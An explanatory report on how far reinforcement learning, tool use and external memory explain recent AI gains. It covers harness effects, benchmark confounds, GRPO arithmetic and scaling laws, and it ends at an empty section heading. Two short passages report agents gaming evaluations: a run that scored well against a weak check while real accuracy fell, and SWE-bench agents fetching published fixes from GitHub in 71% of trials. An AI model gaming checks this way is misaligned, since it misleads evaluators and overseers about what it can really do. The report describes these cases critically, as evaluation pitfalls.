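# Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, tool use and external memory as causes of recent gains in frontier AI models

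## The three ingredients and how to tell their effects apart

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. These models improved quickly between 2024 and 2026, especially at mathematics, programming and tasks that take many steps. Developers had previously improved them mainly by making them larger and training them on more data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, the gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from later stages of training and from extra computation while the model is in use.

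Three ingredients get most of the credit for recent gains. In reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, a model attempts problems, a program checks the results, and training makes the attempts that pass more likely. Tool use lets the model hand work to outside programs such as a search engine or a code interpreter. External memory keeps information outside the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and feeds it back to the model later. It is hard to establish how much each one adds, or whether their gains multiply one another or flatten out, because developers tend to change all three together, along with much else.

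### From base model to working system

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This stage runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model. A base model has absorbed a great deal of information, but it continues text instead of answering questions. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book on training language models with small budgets, gives the example of a base model that is asked "What is the capital of France?" and responds by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy. It does this because one quiz question usually follows another in the training text.

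Post-training is everything that developers do to the model after that. Verma divides it into three types. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate good responses, which is how it learns to answer at all. Preference tuning trains it towards the responses that people prefer, usually as predicted by a second neural network. In reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, a program grades the model's responses instead. A model that learns from its own graded attempts can find a method that no demonstration contained, whereas one that only imitates can at best match its demonstrators.

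Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already sometimes does. In Verma's first run, the model could not yet do the task, so every attempt scored the same and the reward stayed at zero for 156 steps. A later search agent had the same trouble until a short round of fine-tuning on a few hundred well-formed examples got it to produce output the program could grade. Fine-tuning first is common practice but not strictly required. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained R1-Zero directly from a base model, with rewards for matching answers, code that ran correctly and following a set format.

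### An everyday example of each

A model being trained to write code might be asked for a function that sorts a list of dates. The model writes several versions, and a program runs each one against unit tests, which give the function an input and compare its output with the expected one. The training update then adjusts the model's weights to make versions like the passing ones more probable. The setting, here a folder of code with its tests, is called the environment.

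Reinforcement learning on programming problems depends on good tests. DeepSeek wanted to train on programming-contest problems whose official tests were not public. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it had an earlier model write programs that generated candidate tests, threw out any test that known correct solutions failed, and kept the tests that caught wrong solutions. Training against a weak check can make a model less accurate. In one of Verma's runs, the training score stayed at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

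Arithmetic is a common example of tool use. A model that works only in text has to predict the digits of a long multiplication, and it makes mistakes. Skarupke points out in *How LLMs Keep on Getting Better* that a model with a Python tool can write a few lines of code, run them and copy the result. The model does this by issuing a tool call, which is structured text that names an outside program and specifies what it should do.

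A model cannot run anything by itself, so other software, called the harness or, in some papers, the scaffold, has to execute its tool calls. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as a loop. The harness assembles a prompt from the instructions, the list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. If the model responds with a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model responds with a message for the user and no tool call. One user request can involve hundreds of tool calls. Developers can also train a model inside such a loop, so that its use of tools improves along with its reasoning.

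An agent (a model that works in such a loop towards a goal) might use external memory while moving a large program to a new version of a library. Every so often it writes into a file which parts it has finished, which tests still fail and what it has already tried. Hours later, when the early steps have dropped out of its input, it opens the file and carries on. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes an agent that plays the video game *Pokémon* and keeps maps of the places it has explored, notes on which attacks work against which opponents, and tallies over thousands of steps. After its input is cleared, the agent reads its notes and resumes.

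### Working context and external memory

A model's context window is the text it can take in at one time, up to a fixed maximum that covers both the input and the response. The model retains nothing between queries, so the harness resends the history at every step, and the prompt grows with each tool call. The instructions, earlier messages, tool calls and tool results in the window at a given step make up the working context.

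It may also include the model's earlier reasoning. Current models write out private reasoning before they act, and a harness can either drop that text after each step or keep it visible in later steps (retained reasoning). Without retained reasoning, the prompt may show that the model opened a file ten steps ago but not why. The Codex loop puts the reasoning back into the prompt in encrypted form, which OpenAI's servers can decode but the user cannot.

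External memory is information that remains available after the working context is gone, such as notes and files. Compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter version so that work can continue, also counts, although its output goes straight back into the context window. According to Bolin, the model in early versions of Codex wrote a summary in ordinary language, which became the new starting point. Codex now uses a service that returns an encrypted item instead. Bolin, a developer, writes that this item preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation, but gives no measurement of this. A milder option is to clear old tool results but keep a record of the calls, which Anthropic recommends when the agent can fetch the results again.

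External memory can matter even when the context window isn't full. Anthropic reports that models recall information from their context less accurately as the context grows, an effect engineers call context rot. A short set of notes may therefore work better than a complete transcript, though it may omit a detail the model later needs.

Many experiments change working context and external memory at once. The best-known cases come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that scores on the public tasks tripled when the company turned on retained reasoning and compaction together. This comparison alone can't show how much each setting contributed. ARC Prize, which organises the benchmark, tested one model with two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a harness that let it carry forward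 notes of its own choosing, and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests and compacted long histories. The weights were the same both times, so the 37-point difference came from the harness. But the first harness already included one kind of memory, and the second combined a richer working context with another kind, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

### Why a higher score does not name its cause

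When a new model beats its predecessor by 15 points, the two differ in many ways. Skarupke lists what changed over the two years to January 2026. Models began to reason before answering, use tools and run inside better harnesses. Context windows grew from 8,192 tokens in Meta's Llama 3 to about 128,000 in Llama 3.1. Less visibly, developers curated their training data more carefully, switched to designs that activate only a fraction of the network for each token, found better optimisation methods and bought faster chips. Skarupke attributes progress to small improvements in a hundred directions, few of which would matter much alone. This explanation competes with any that credits three ingredients, and scores alone cannot rule it out.

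*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared the trends of reasoning models and other models on four measures of capability. Progress had sped up on three of them, and the best fit for those three was a separate trend for reasoning models, two to three times as steep. But "reasoning model" is a loose label, and the causes are harder to separate because developers scaled up reinforcement learning, lengthened the models' reasoning and spent more inference compute (the computation a trained model uses to answer) within the same few months. Epoch AI adds that the three measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. One would expect this pattern if reinforcement learning caused much of the speed-up, but also if developers had put most of their effort into those fields.

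Developers could settle some of this by publishing their internal comparisons, but they seldom do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the lack of public information on how advanced models are built as one of the main gaps in the evidence.

Even two scores on the same benchmark may come from different harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that six leading models spanned only 4.9 points on SWE-bench Pro, a software repair benchmark, when all of them ran in one standard harness, while Claude Opus 4.5 alone moved by 9.5 points between that harness and another. By contrast, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimates, after adjusting for benchmark difficulty, that the effects of model choice span a range 5.2 times as wide as those of harness choice. The two results are compatible because leading models score close together, so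 a harness can easily reorder them, while a comparison that includes weaker models will find large gaps between models.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, reran the same model in the same harness, a control that most such comparisons lack. Across seven models and three harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs with tests, switching the harness changed the outcome of about as many tasks as a plain rerun did. Some pairings of model and harness showed larger effects, but the direction depended on the model. The OpenCode harness trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, but led one of them by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on a harder set of 45 tasks. A harness gain measured on one model is therefore poor evidence of the gain on another.

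A score can also rise because the test got easier, as Jarmak (2026) points out about agent evaluation in general in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*. In Liu and Han's early runs, the agents had web access, and in 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models the agent fetched the published fix from GitHub, the site that hosts the code. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access. If they had instead compared scores with and without the web, web access would have looked very powerful.

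### The kinds of evidence

Five kinds of evidence bear on what each ingredient adds.

| Evidence | What researchers compare | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' training reports | A model before and after a stage of training | The developer chooses what to publish, and several parts of the recipe often change together |
| Controlled experiments | Runs that differ in one component (an ablation) or in the amount of it | Cost confines most of them to small models, and the results may not carry over to the largest |
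| Same-model comparisons | One finished model with a tool or memory and without it | They cannot show what training contributed, and the reduced version may face conditions it never trained for |
| Estimates from published scores | Many models at once, by statistical fitting | The inputs, such as the computation behind each model, are often guesses, and the ingredients arrived together |
| Trend lines and records of real work | Capability or output over time | Nothing stays fixed: models, users and tasks all change |

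Same-model comparisons can misstate what tools add, even though they keep the weights fixed. Liu and Han cite a finding that models fine-tuned on the records of one harness lose up to 29 points when moved to another, while base models vary far less. If a developer trains a model with tools and then tests it without them, the drop in score may partly reflect how badly the model copes with an unfamiliar setting.

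### Compounding, plateaus and the two-by-two test

Two ingredients compound when together they add more than the sum of what each adds alone. An ingredient has reached a plateau when further investment in it adds little or nothing. To test for compounding, a researcher needs four scores, one for each combination of two ingredients. The numbers here are invented:

| | Without memory | With memory |
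|---|---|---|
| Less reinforcement learning | 20% | 30% |
| More reinforcement learning | 40% | 60% |

Memory alone adds 10 points to the 20% baseline and reinforcement learning alone adds 20, so the two together would score 50% if their effects just added up. They score 60%, so compounding accounts for the extra 10 points.

Points are a poor unit for this, because a gain of 10 points is a different achievement at 20% than at 85%. Statisticians often prefer the log-odds scale. The odds of success are the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing, and the log-odds are their logarithm:

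$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds. In the example, the odds start at 20/80, or 0.25. Memory raises them to 30/70, a factor of 1.71, and reinforcement learning raises them to 40/60, a factor of 2.67. If the two effects added up in log-odds, the combined odds would be 0.25 × 1.71 × 2.67, or about 1.14, which is a score of 53%. The actual score of 60% is above that as well, so the effects compound on either scale. If the combined score had been 52%, they would have compounded in points but fallen slightly short of adding up in log-odds.

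There is a good reason to favour log-odds for test scores. When Epoch AI combined several mathematics benchmarks into one index, it modelled the chance that model *i* answers question *j* correctly as

$$\sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i - b_j)\big)$$

where σ is the S-shaped function that turns log-odds back into a probability, θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. An ingredient that adds a fixed amount of ability then adds a fixed amount of log-odds on any given question, and the gain in points depends on where the model started.

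Whether two ingredients interact depends partly on the scale used to measure their effects. In the invented table, memory multiplies the score by 1.5, reinforcement learning doubles it, and the two together triple it. The combined gain in points is larger than the sum of the separate gains, which is an interaction on an additive scale, but there is no interaction on a ratio scale because 1.5 times 2 is 3. A claim that ingredients compound is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale.

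Researchers who compare harnesses already use versions of this test. *MedicalHarness* (2026) splits the variation in scores into parts due to the model, the harness, their interaction and repeated runs. *Harness-Bench* (2026) computes the interaction for each pairing by taking its score, subtracting the model's average and the harness's average, and adding back the overall average. For the invented pair this gives 60 − 50 − 45 + 37.5, or 2.5 points. That is only a quarter of the 10 points of compounding, because the formula spreads them evenly over the four cells. The result also depends on which models are in the table. Leaving the model Qwen3.8 out of the *Harness-Bench* calculation reduced the interaction between GLM-5.3-Flash and the harness Goose from 4.62 points to 1.92.

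Noise is the larger practical obstacle. The test compares a difference with another difference, so the errors of all four scores add up. If each invented score came from a separate sample of 100 tasks, the 10 points of compounding would have a standard error of about 9 points and would be almost no evidence of a real effect. About 340 tasks per score would reduce the error to 5 points. Running all four systems on the same tasks helps, but even comparing two systems takes many tasks. Liu and Han calculate that an experiment with 45 tasks detects a difference of a dozen points only about half the time.

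### Scores near the ceiling

Suppose the four invented systems take an easier test, on which every question is easier by the same amount in log-odds and the plainest system scores 90%. The systems are unchanged, so the odds rise by the same factors as before. The system with memory now scores 93.9%, the one with more reinforcement learning 96%, and the one with both 98.2%. Adding the two separate gains in points would give 99.9%, so the two ingredients appear to help less together than separately, even though they compound. Adding the gains in log-odds gives 97.6%, which still shows the compounding, but only as about half a point, or three tasks in a benchmark of 500. For comparison, Liu and Han cite a study in which ten runs of one unchanged system on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points.

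Because scores are compressed near the top of the scale, continued progress can look like a plateau. Doubling the odds of success raises a score of 40% to 57%, but a score of 96% only to 98%. The second gain looks like diminishing returns, although the model now fails half as often. The highest attainable score can also be below 100%, since some questions are faulty or unanswerable. For one benchmark, WeirdML, Epoch AI therefore rescales each score between the rate expected from guessing and the highest attainable score before fitting its statistical model.

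Some real scores are already near the maximum. In Liu and Han's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 95.1%, 93.1% and 93.4% of 391 tasks in three different harnesses, and we can infer little from this narrow spread about what the harnesses would contribute on harder work. The model's results on the 45 hardest tasks were also close together, at 36 to 38 passes, but 45 tasks are too few to rule out a moderate difference. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 is the extreme case, because the score has no room left to reflect an improvement in the model's memory.

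Effects are just as hard to see at the bottom of the scale. OpenAI reports that its earlier model GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3. An ingredient that doubled the model's odds would have raised that score to only 0.8%.

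## What developers report from their own training runs

Developers who publish anything about their reinforcement learning usually publish a curve showing the model's score on some test rising during training. Reading such a curve requires some idea of what happens in a single training step. Many published runs use a version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) while training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model at DeepSeek.

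### One round of training with GRPO

A round of training starts with a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a competition question with a known numerical result. The model writes several answers; DeepSeek used 16 per question for R1-Zero. The model picks each token partly at random, so the answers differ, and some may be right and others wrong. A program compares each final answer with the known one and assigns a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

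The algorithm then compares each answer with the rest of its group. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. The advantages add up to zero because the four positive ones cancel the twelve smaller negative ones.

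Finally, the training update changes the model's weights so that the tokens in answers with a positive advantage become more probable and the tokens in the others less so. For each token, it tries to increase

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D$$

where ρ is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The clip function holds ρ between the two limits. With ε at 0.2, there is nothing more to gain from a token in a right answer once it has become 20% more probable, which keeps a single lucky group from changing the model too much. The last term penalises drift, *D*, away from a reference copy of the model. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, tight limits blocked the update for many tokens and hurt performance, so DeepSeek set ε to 10 when it trained R1. That is hardly a limit at all.

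Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so the update also reinforces any mistaken steps in a correct answer. These mistakes can average out only over many groups. In each round, the model writes new answers with its updated weights. Shao and colleagues tested the effect of this on a 1.3-billion-parameter model by fine-tuning on correct answers only. Correct answers from the current model worked better than those from the starting model, and the difference appeared later in training, when the two models had diverged.

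The size of the push depends on how rare success is:

| Right answers out of 16 | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none to penalise |

The model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all right or all wrong, because every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. (Software usually adds a tiny number to the formula's denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The recipe in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore discards such groups.

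The 16 answers in a group are often all right or all wrong. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, all 16 will be wrong in 85% of groups, and if it solves the problem 99% of the time, all 16 will be right in 85% of groups. At a success rate of 25%, only 1% of groups are uniform. The model learns from groups with mixed results, so it learns mostly from problems of middling difficulty, and a fixed set of problems becomes less useful as the model improves. A flattening curve may mean that the developer has run out of suitable problems.

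The way answers are checked also affects what a model learns. *DeepSeek-R1* lists 22,000 multiple-choice science questions among the training data, with four to eight options each. A model that guesses on a four-option question will get about 4 of 16 attempts right, as in the worked example, and the update will then reinforce whatever reasoning preceded the lucky guesses.

GRPO is attractive mainly because it takes less compute than the older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO trains a second network of about the same size as the model to predict how much reward to expect, while GRPO uses the group's average reward. DeepSeek compared the two on a mathematics task with a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did much worse than GRPO with one parameter at its usual setting, but came close after tuning.

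### From DeepSeekMath to DeepSeek-R1

In 2024 reinforcement learning was a final training step that added modest gains. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the DeepSeekMath model's predecessor scored 12.5%. Shao and colleagues raised this to 36.2% with more pretraining on mathematical text, to 46.8% with supervised fine-tuning and to 51.7% with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The odds of a correct answer rose by factors of 4.0, 1.5 and 1.2, so reinforcement learning contributed least by this measure as well as in percentage points. Its gains carried over to CMATH, a Chinese test outside the reinforcement learning data, where the score rose from 84.6% to 88.8%. The rewards came from a second neural network, which Shao and colleagues had trained on answers that a rule marked right or wrong.

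In *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI replaced the learned reward model with a program that checked each response, and called the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A correct response earned 10 points and an incorrect one earned none. The institute trained with PPO on about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems and half instructions with checkable constraints. Adding a learned reward score to the program's score made the results noisier.

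The gains were small and mostly confined to the skills in the training data. The 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on the school mathematics test GSM8K, from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH and from 81.1% to 82.4% on instruction following. Its average over all benchmarks rose only from 64.4 to 64.8. The 70-billion-parameter model's average rose from 75.9 to 76.0, and its GSM8K score stayed at 93.5%, which was probably close to the ceiling.

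Even these figures are a little high, because the team tested the model at regular intervals during training and kept the version that did best on MATH and instruction following, two of the three skills the run was meant to improve. Choosing the best of many noisy scores tends to overstate how good the chosen version is. The team also found that models which drifted further from their starting point typically had lower average scores, so more reinforcement learning was not always better.

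DeepSeek combined GRPO with rewards computed by a program, on a much larger scale. R1-Zero began as a base model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active per token. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, for a total of 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the run took about 101,000 GPU-hours, or $202,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The 70-billion-parameter run in *Tulu 3* took about 2,900 GPU-hours, though on different chips.

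R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Older summaries, such as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), give 71.0%, the figure in the first version of DeepSeek's paper. The competition has only 30 questions, and DeepSeek averaged the results of 64 attempts at each. Averaging removes most of the luck in individual answers but doesn't show how the model would do on other questions.

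Part of the rise comes from the starting point, since a base model is poor at answering questions. DeepSeek's V3, which has the same base but conventional post-training, scored 39.2%. R1-Zero's odds of success are 5.5 times V3's and 19 times the raw base model's. The smaller ratio is a better estimate of what this training added over conventional post-training, and it is still very large.

More computation at the time of answering also contributed. DeepSeek reports that the model's answers grew steadily longer during training, reaching thousands of tokens. At step 8,200 the company doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both the score and the length of the answers jumped. The model's use of the word "wait", which DeepSeek treats as a sign that the model is reconsidering its work, also spiked after about step 8,000. DeepSeek presents such behaviour as emerging by itself,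 but the company raised the length limit at around the same time. The published curve can't show whether the model reasoned better or only had room to reason for longer.

The later training of R1 provides a cleaner comparison, because DeepSeek published scores for the intermediate versions. It first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand reworked R1-Zero answers (Dev1), then applied reinforcement learning (Dev2). For Dev3, it went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples, most of them correct answers sampled from Dev2. Another round of reinforcement learning turned Dev3 into R1.

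| Version | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 (Chinese olympiad) | Codeforces rating (programming) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (general helpfulness) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3, conventional post-training | 39.2% | 43.2% | 1134 | 70.0% |
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 88.1% | 1444 | 24.7% |
| Dev1 | 59.0% | 58.0% | 1534 | 50.1% |
| Dev2 | 74.0% | 73.9% | 1687 | 55.8% |
| Dev3 | 78.1% | 77.3% | 1746 | 62.1% |
| R1 | 79.8% | 78.8% | 2029 | 87.6% |

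Reinforcement learning was the only training step between Dev1 and Dev2, and it added 15 points on AIME and 16 on CNMO. Dev3 matched or beat Dev2 on all four tests with supervised fine-tuning alone, but its training examples came from a model that reinforcement learning had already improved. Once such examples exist, another model can get much of the benefit by training on them, without reinforcement learning of its own. A developer that fine-tunes a new model on its older models' answers may therefore report a small gain from the reinforcement learning stage, even though much of the capability came from earlier reinforcement learning.

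The gains were largest where DeepSeek had done the most reinforcement learning. R1 beat V3 by 41 points on AIME but by only 7 on SWE-bench Verified, where it scored 49.2% against 42.0%. DeepSeek says it had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took too long to run. This supports the idea that the training caused the gains, although mathematics scores may simply be easier to improve.

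Leaked test questions are another possible explanation for high scores. DeepSeek removed about six million mathematical texts from its pretraining data because they shared a ten-word sequence with a test, but it acknowledges that this can't catch paraphrases. The data ran to July 2024, months after AIME 2024 but before CNMO 2024, so R1-Zero's 88.1% on CNMO is stronger evidence than its AIME score. DeepSeek also found many answers by OpenAI models in the web pages it had collected, so the base model may have already learned some of the reasoning that reinforcement learning brought out.

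*Reasoning Curriculum* attributes GRPO's popularity to its efficiency and R1's success, and uses a variant without the drift penalty. Developers are now working on the limits DeepSeek listed for R1. For example, R1 could not use tools, and developers now run reinforcement learning on long tasks that consist largely of tool calls.

### Muse Spark's curves

In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, a proprietary model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports "log-linear growth" in Pass@1 and Pass@16 on the training tasks as the number of reinforcement learning steps increases. Pass@1 is the share of tasks the model solves in one attempt, and Pass@16 the share it solves at least once in 16 attempts. Accuracy on tasks outside the training set also rose smoothly, which Meta takes as evidence that the gains generalise predictably.

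Under a log-linear law, each tenfold increase in steps adds the same number of points. If going from 100 to 1,000 steps added 10 points, the next 10 points would take another 9,000 steps. Gains can therefore be predictable even though each one takes more steps than the last. Steps are an imperfect measure of computation, because a step uses more of it when the model writes longer answers. Later sections cover experiments that fit such laws to runs with known amounts of compute.

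Meta concludes from the two curves that training made the model more reliable "without compromising reasoning diversity". Pass@16 does carry information that Pass@1 lacks. A model that solves every task a quarter of the time has a Pass@1 of 25% and a Pass@16 of 99%, while a model that always solves the same quarter of the tasks and never any others scores 25% on both. A rising Pass@16 means the model is succeeding at least occasionally on more tasks, and in a run with groups of 16 those are the tasks it can learn from.

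But Pass@16 measures whether any of 16 attempts succeeds, whatever the method, so a model that always used one effective method would score well. Sixteen attempts are also too few to detect rare successes reliably. A model with a 1% success rate on a task will solve it in only 15% of such sets, so Pass@16 would barely fall if training removed that ability. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports GRPO runs in which Pass@1 often rose while Pass@1024 fell. Those models were much smaller than Meta's, which may behave differently, but Meta's two curves can't rule out the same pattern.

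Meta also penalised the model for long reasoning. The company reports that on some tests, including AIME, the model first improved by reasoning for longer. It then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, which Meta calls thought compression, before lengthening its reasoning again and improving further.

GRPO's arithmetic suggests how the first two phases could arise. Meta gives neither its algorithm nor the form of the penalty, so this is only an illustration. Suppose the penalty subtracts 0.01 from the reward for every 1,000 tokens, and 4 of the 16 answers in a group are right. Two of the right answers use 2,000 tokens, two use 8,000, and the wrong ones use 5,000 each. The short right answers get an advantage of +1.80 and the long ones +1.66, so correctness matters far more than length. Now suppose all 16 answers are right, half of them short and half long. Without a penalty,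 every advantage would be zero. With it, the short answers get +1 and the long ones −1, and a penalty a tenth as large would give the same result. Length therefore starts to dominate once the model reliably solves the problems. The example doesn't explain why the reasoning later grew again.

Muse Spark also used relatively few tokens in outside measurements. *Life After Llama*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model used about 59 million tokens on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, against roughly 158 million for Claude Opus 4.6, and scored 52 to Opus's 53. This comparison can't show that the penalty caused the difference in token use, because the two models differ in many other ways.

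Pretraining is the larger confound. Meta rebuilt its pretraining over the nine months before the release, changing the model's architecture, the optimisation method and the selection of data. It fitted a scaling law to a series of small models and concluded that the new recipe reaches the same capabilities as Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the training computation. The reinforcement learning curve follows one model, so better pretraining can't by itself make it rise, but pretraining may have determined where the curve began and how quickly the model learned. Any comparison of Muse Spark with Llama 4 combines the effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning.

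VentureBeat mistakenly attributed the tenfold saving to thought compression, but Meta credits it to pretraining. Thought compression shortens the answers of a model that already exists, so it could not have reduced the computation needed to pretrain that model.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* (July 2026) announced major gains in tool use, computer use and coding. In April, Meta had named coding and long agentic tasks as weaknesses. Better scores on these tasks don't show how much of the improvement came from more reinforcement learning.

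### Limits of self-reported curves

Meta describes the growth as smooth and log-linear, but its curve has no numbers on the axes, and its text doesn't give the starting score, final score, number of steps or name of the held-out test. Other researchers therefore can't calculate how many points a tenfold increase added, or compare the slope with their own. *Life After Llama* also lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Xiaomi gave more detail in October 2026. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) plots scores on a named coding benchmark against the dollars Xiaomi spent on reinforcement learning, with the larger model rising from 58.4 to 72.6.

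Gains that look log-linear over a short range of training may also be about to flatten, because a straight line on a logarithmic axis and a curve that will soon flatten can fit the same points about equally well. Cheng and colleagues fitted both to their own runs, and how well the fits predicted later scores depended on the training data and the test. Meta's claim of predictable gains would be easier to assess if the company had published a forecast before the end of a run and then compared it with the result.

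Developers also choose which tests to show. In the *DeepSeek-R1* table, R1-Zero beats R1 by 9 points on CNMO and trails it by 63 on AlpacaEval, so a shorter list of tests could make either model look better. A held-out task may also closely resemble the training tasks. GSM8K's test questions were new to the Tulu 3 models, but the training set contained thousands of questions of the same type. Improvement on such a test shows that a model hasn't merely memorised answers, but Meta's word "generalize" could be read to mean more than that.

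The most serious gap is the lack of a control run. To measure what reinforcement learning adds, a developer would train a second copy of the same base model with the same amount of computation but another method, such as more supervised fine-tuning, and test both versions with the same limit on answer length. Meta reports no such run. DeepSeek's comparison of V3 with R1-Zero comes closer, since both start from the same base, but they also differ in training data, in the kind of reward and in how long they reason before answering. In R1's pipeline, the 15-point gain from Dev1 to Dev2 has a proper baseline, but there is no version of Dev1 that received an equal amount of some other training.

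## Experiments that vary the amount of reinforcement learning

A developer's training curve rarely shows how much compute each point took. Researchers can measure this by training one model for a long time, recording its score against the GPU-hours spent, and then repeating the run with one part of the method changed. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) did this with more than 400,000 GPU-hours in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a project based largely at Meta.

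Most of the experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters, which the team first fine-tuned on examples of written-out reasoning. The training problems came from Polaris-53K, a set of about 53,000 math problems with checkable answers. In each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 48 problems. The team held back 1,000 problems of the same kind from training and, every 100 steps, measured the model's average pass rate on them over 16 attempts each. One pass through the training set took about 1,500 GPU-hours, so the longer runs went through the same problems many times.

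### The log-sigmoid and log-linear laws

Khatri and colleagues describe each run with a log-sigmoid law, under which the pass rate after *C* GPU-hours is

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here *R*₀ is the pass rate before reinforcement learning, and *A* is the ceiling, which the model approaches however long it trains but never passes. *C*mid is the number of GPU-hours at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. If *f* is the share of the eventual gain that the model has made so far, the law becomes

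$$\frac{f}{1-f} = \left(\frac{C}{C_{\text{mid}}}\right)^B$$

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the odds on the left by the same factor, 10 to the power *B*. The score climbs slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the ceiling. The final slowdown may occur partly because, under GRPO, a problem that the model solves on every attempt no longer changes its weights.

The log-linear law has no ceiling:

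$$R(C) = R_{\text{ref}} + b\,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{C}{C_{\text{ref}}}\right)$$

*R*ref is the score at some reference amount of compute, *C*ref, and *b* is the number of points that each tenfold increase adds.

In a hypothetical run, the model starts at 20%, its ceiling is 60%, *B* is 1 and *C*mid is 10,000 GPU-hours. Under the log-sigmoid law, it has made half of its 40-point gain at 10,000 hours and scores 40%. At 100,000 hours it scores 20 + 40/1.1, or about 56%. A log-linear line that touches this curve at the midpoint and has the same slope there rises by (*A* − *R*₀) × *B* × ln(10)/4, or about 23 points, per tenfold increase in GPU-hours. The line therefore predicts about 63% at 100,000 hours, which is above the 60% ceiling.

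| GPU-hours | Log-sigmoid law | Log-linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23.6% | 17.0% |
| 5,000 | 33.3% | 33.1% |
| 10,000 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 20,000 | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| 100,000 | 56.4% | 63.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 59.6% | 86.1% |

Between 5,000 and 20,000 hours, the two laws differ by at most 0.3 points. A score from one attempt at each of 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a researcher whose run covered only that range could not tell which law it followed. Outside that range, the log-linear law predicts a score below the model's starting score at 1,000 hours and above 100% beyond about 4 million hours. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) derives the log-linear law as a first-order approximation to the log-sigmoid law. The approximation's slope is small near the starting score and near the ceiling, and largest in between.

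It is also hard to estimate the height of the ceiling from a short run. A log-sigmoid curve with a ceiling of 100%, a *B* of 0.66 and a midpoint of 57,000 hours stays within 0.75 points of the invented curve from 5,000 to 20,000 hours, but at 100,000 hours it reaches 67%, while the invented curve reaches 56%. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* reports this problem in its own experiments, where the ceiling was "weakly identified" because the runs stopped before the plateau. Meta's curves for Muse Spark leave the ceiling equally uncertain.

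### The 100,000 GPU-hour run

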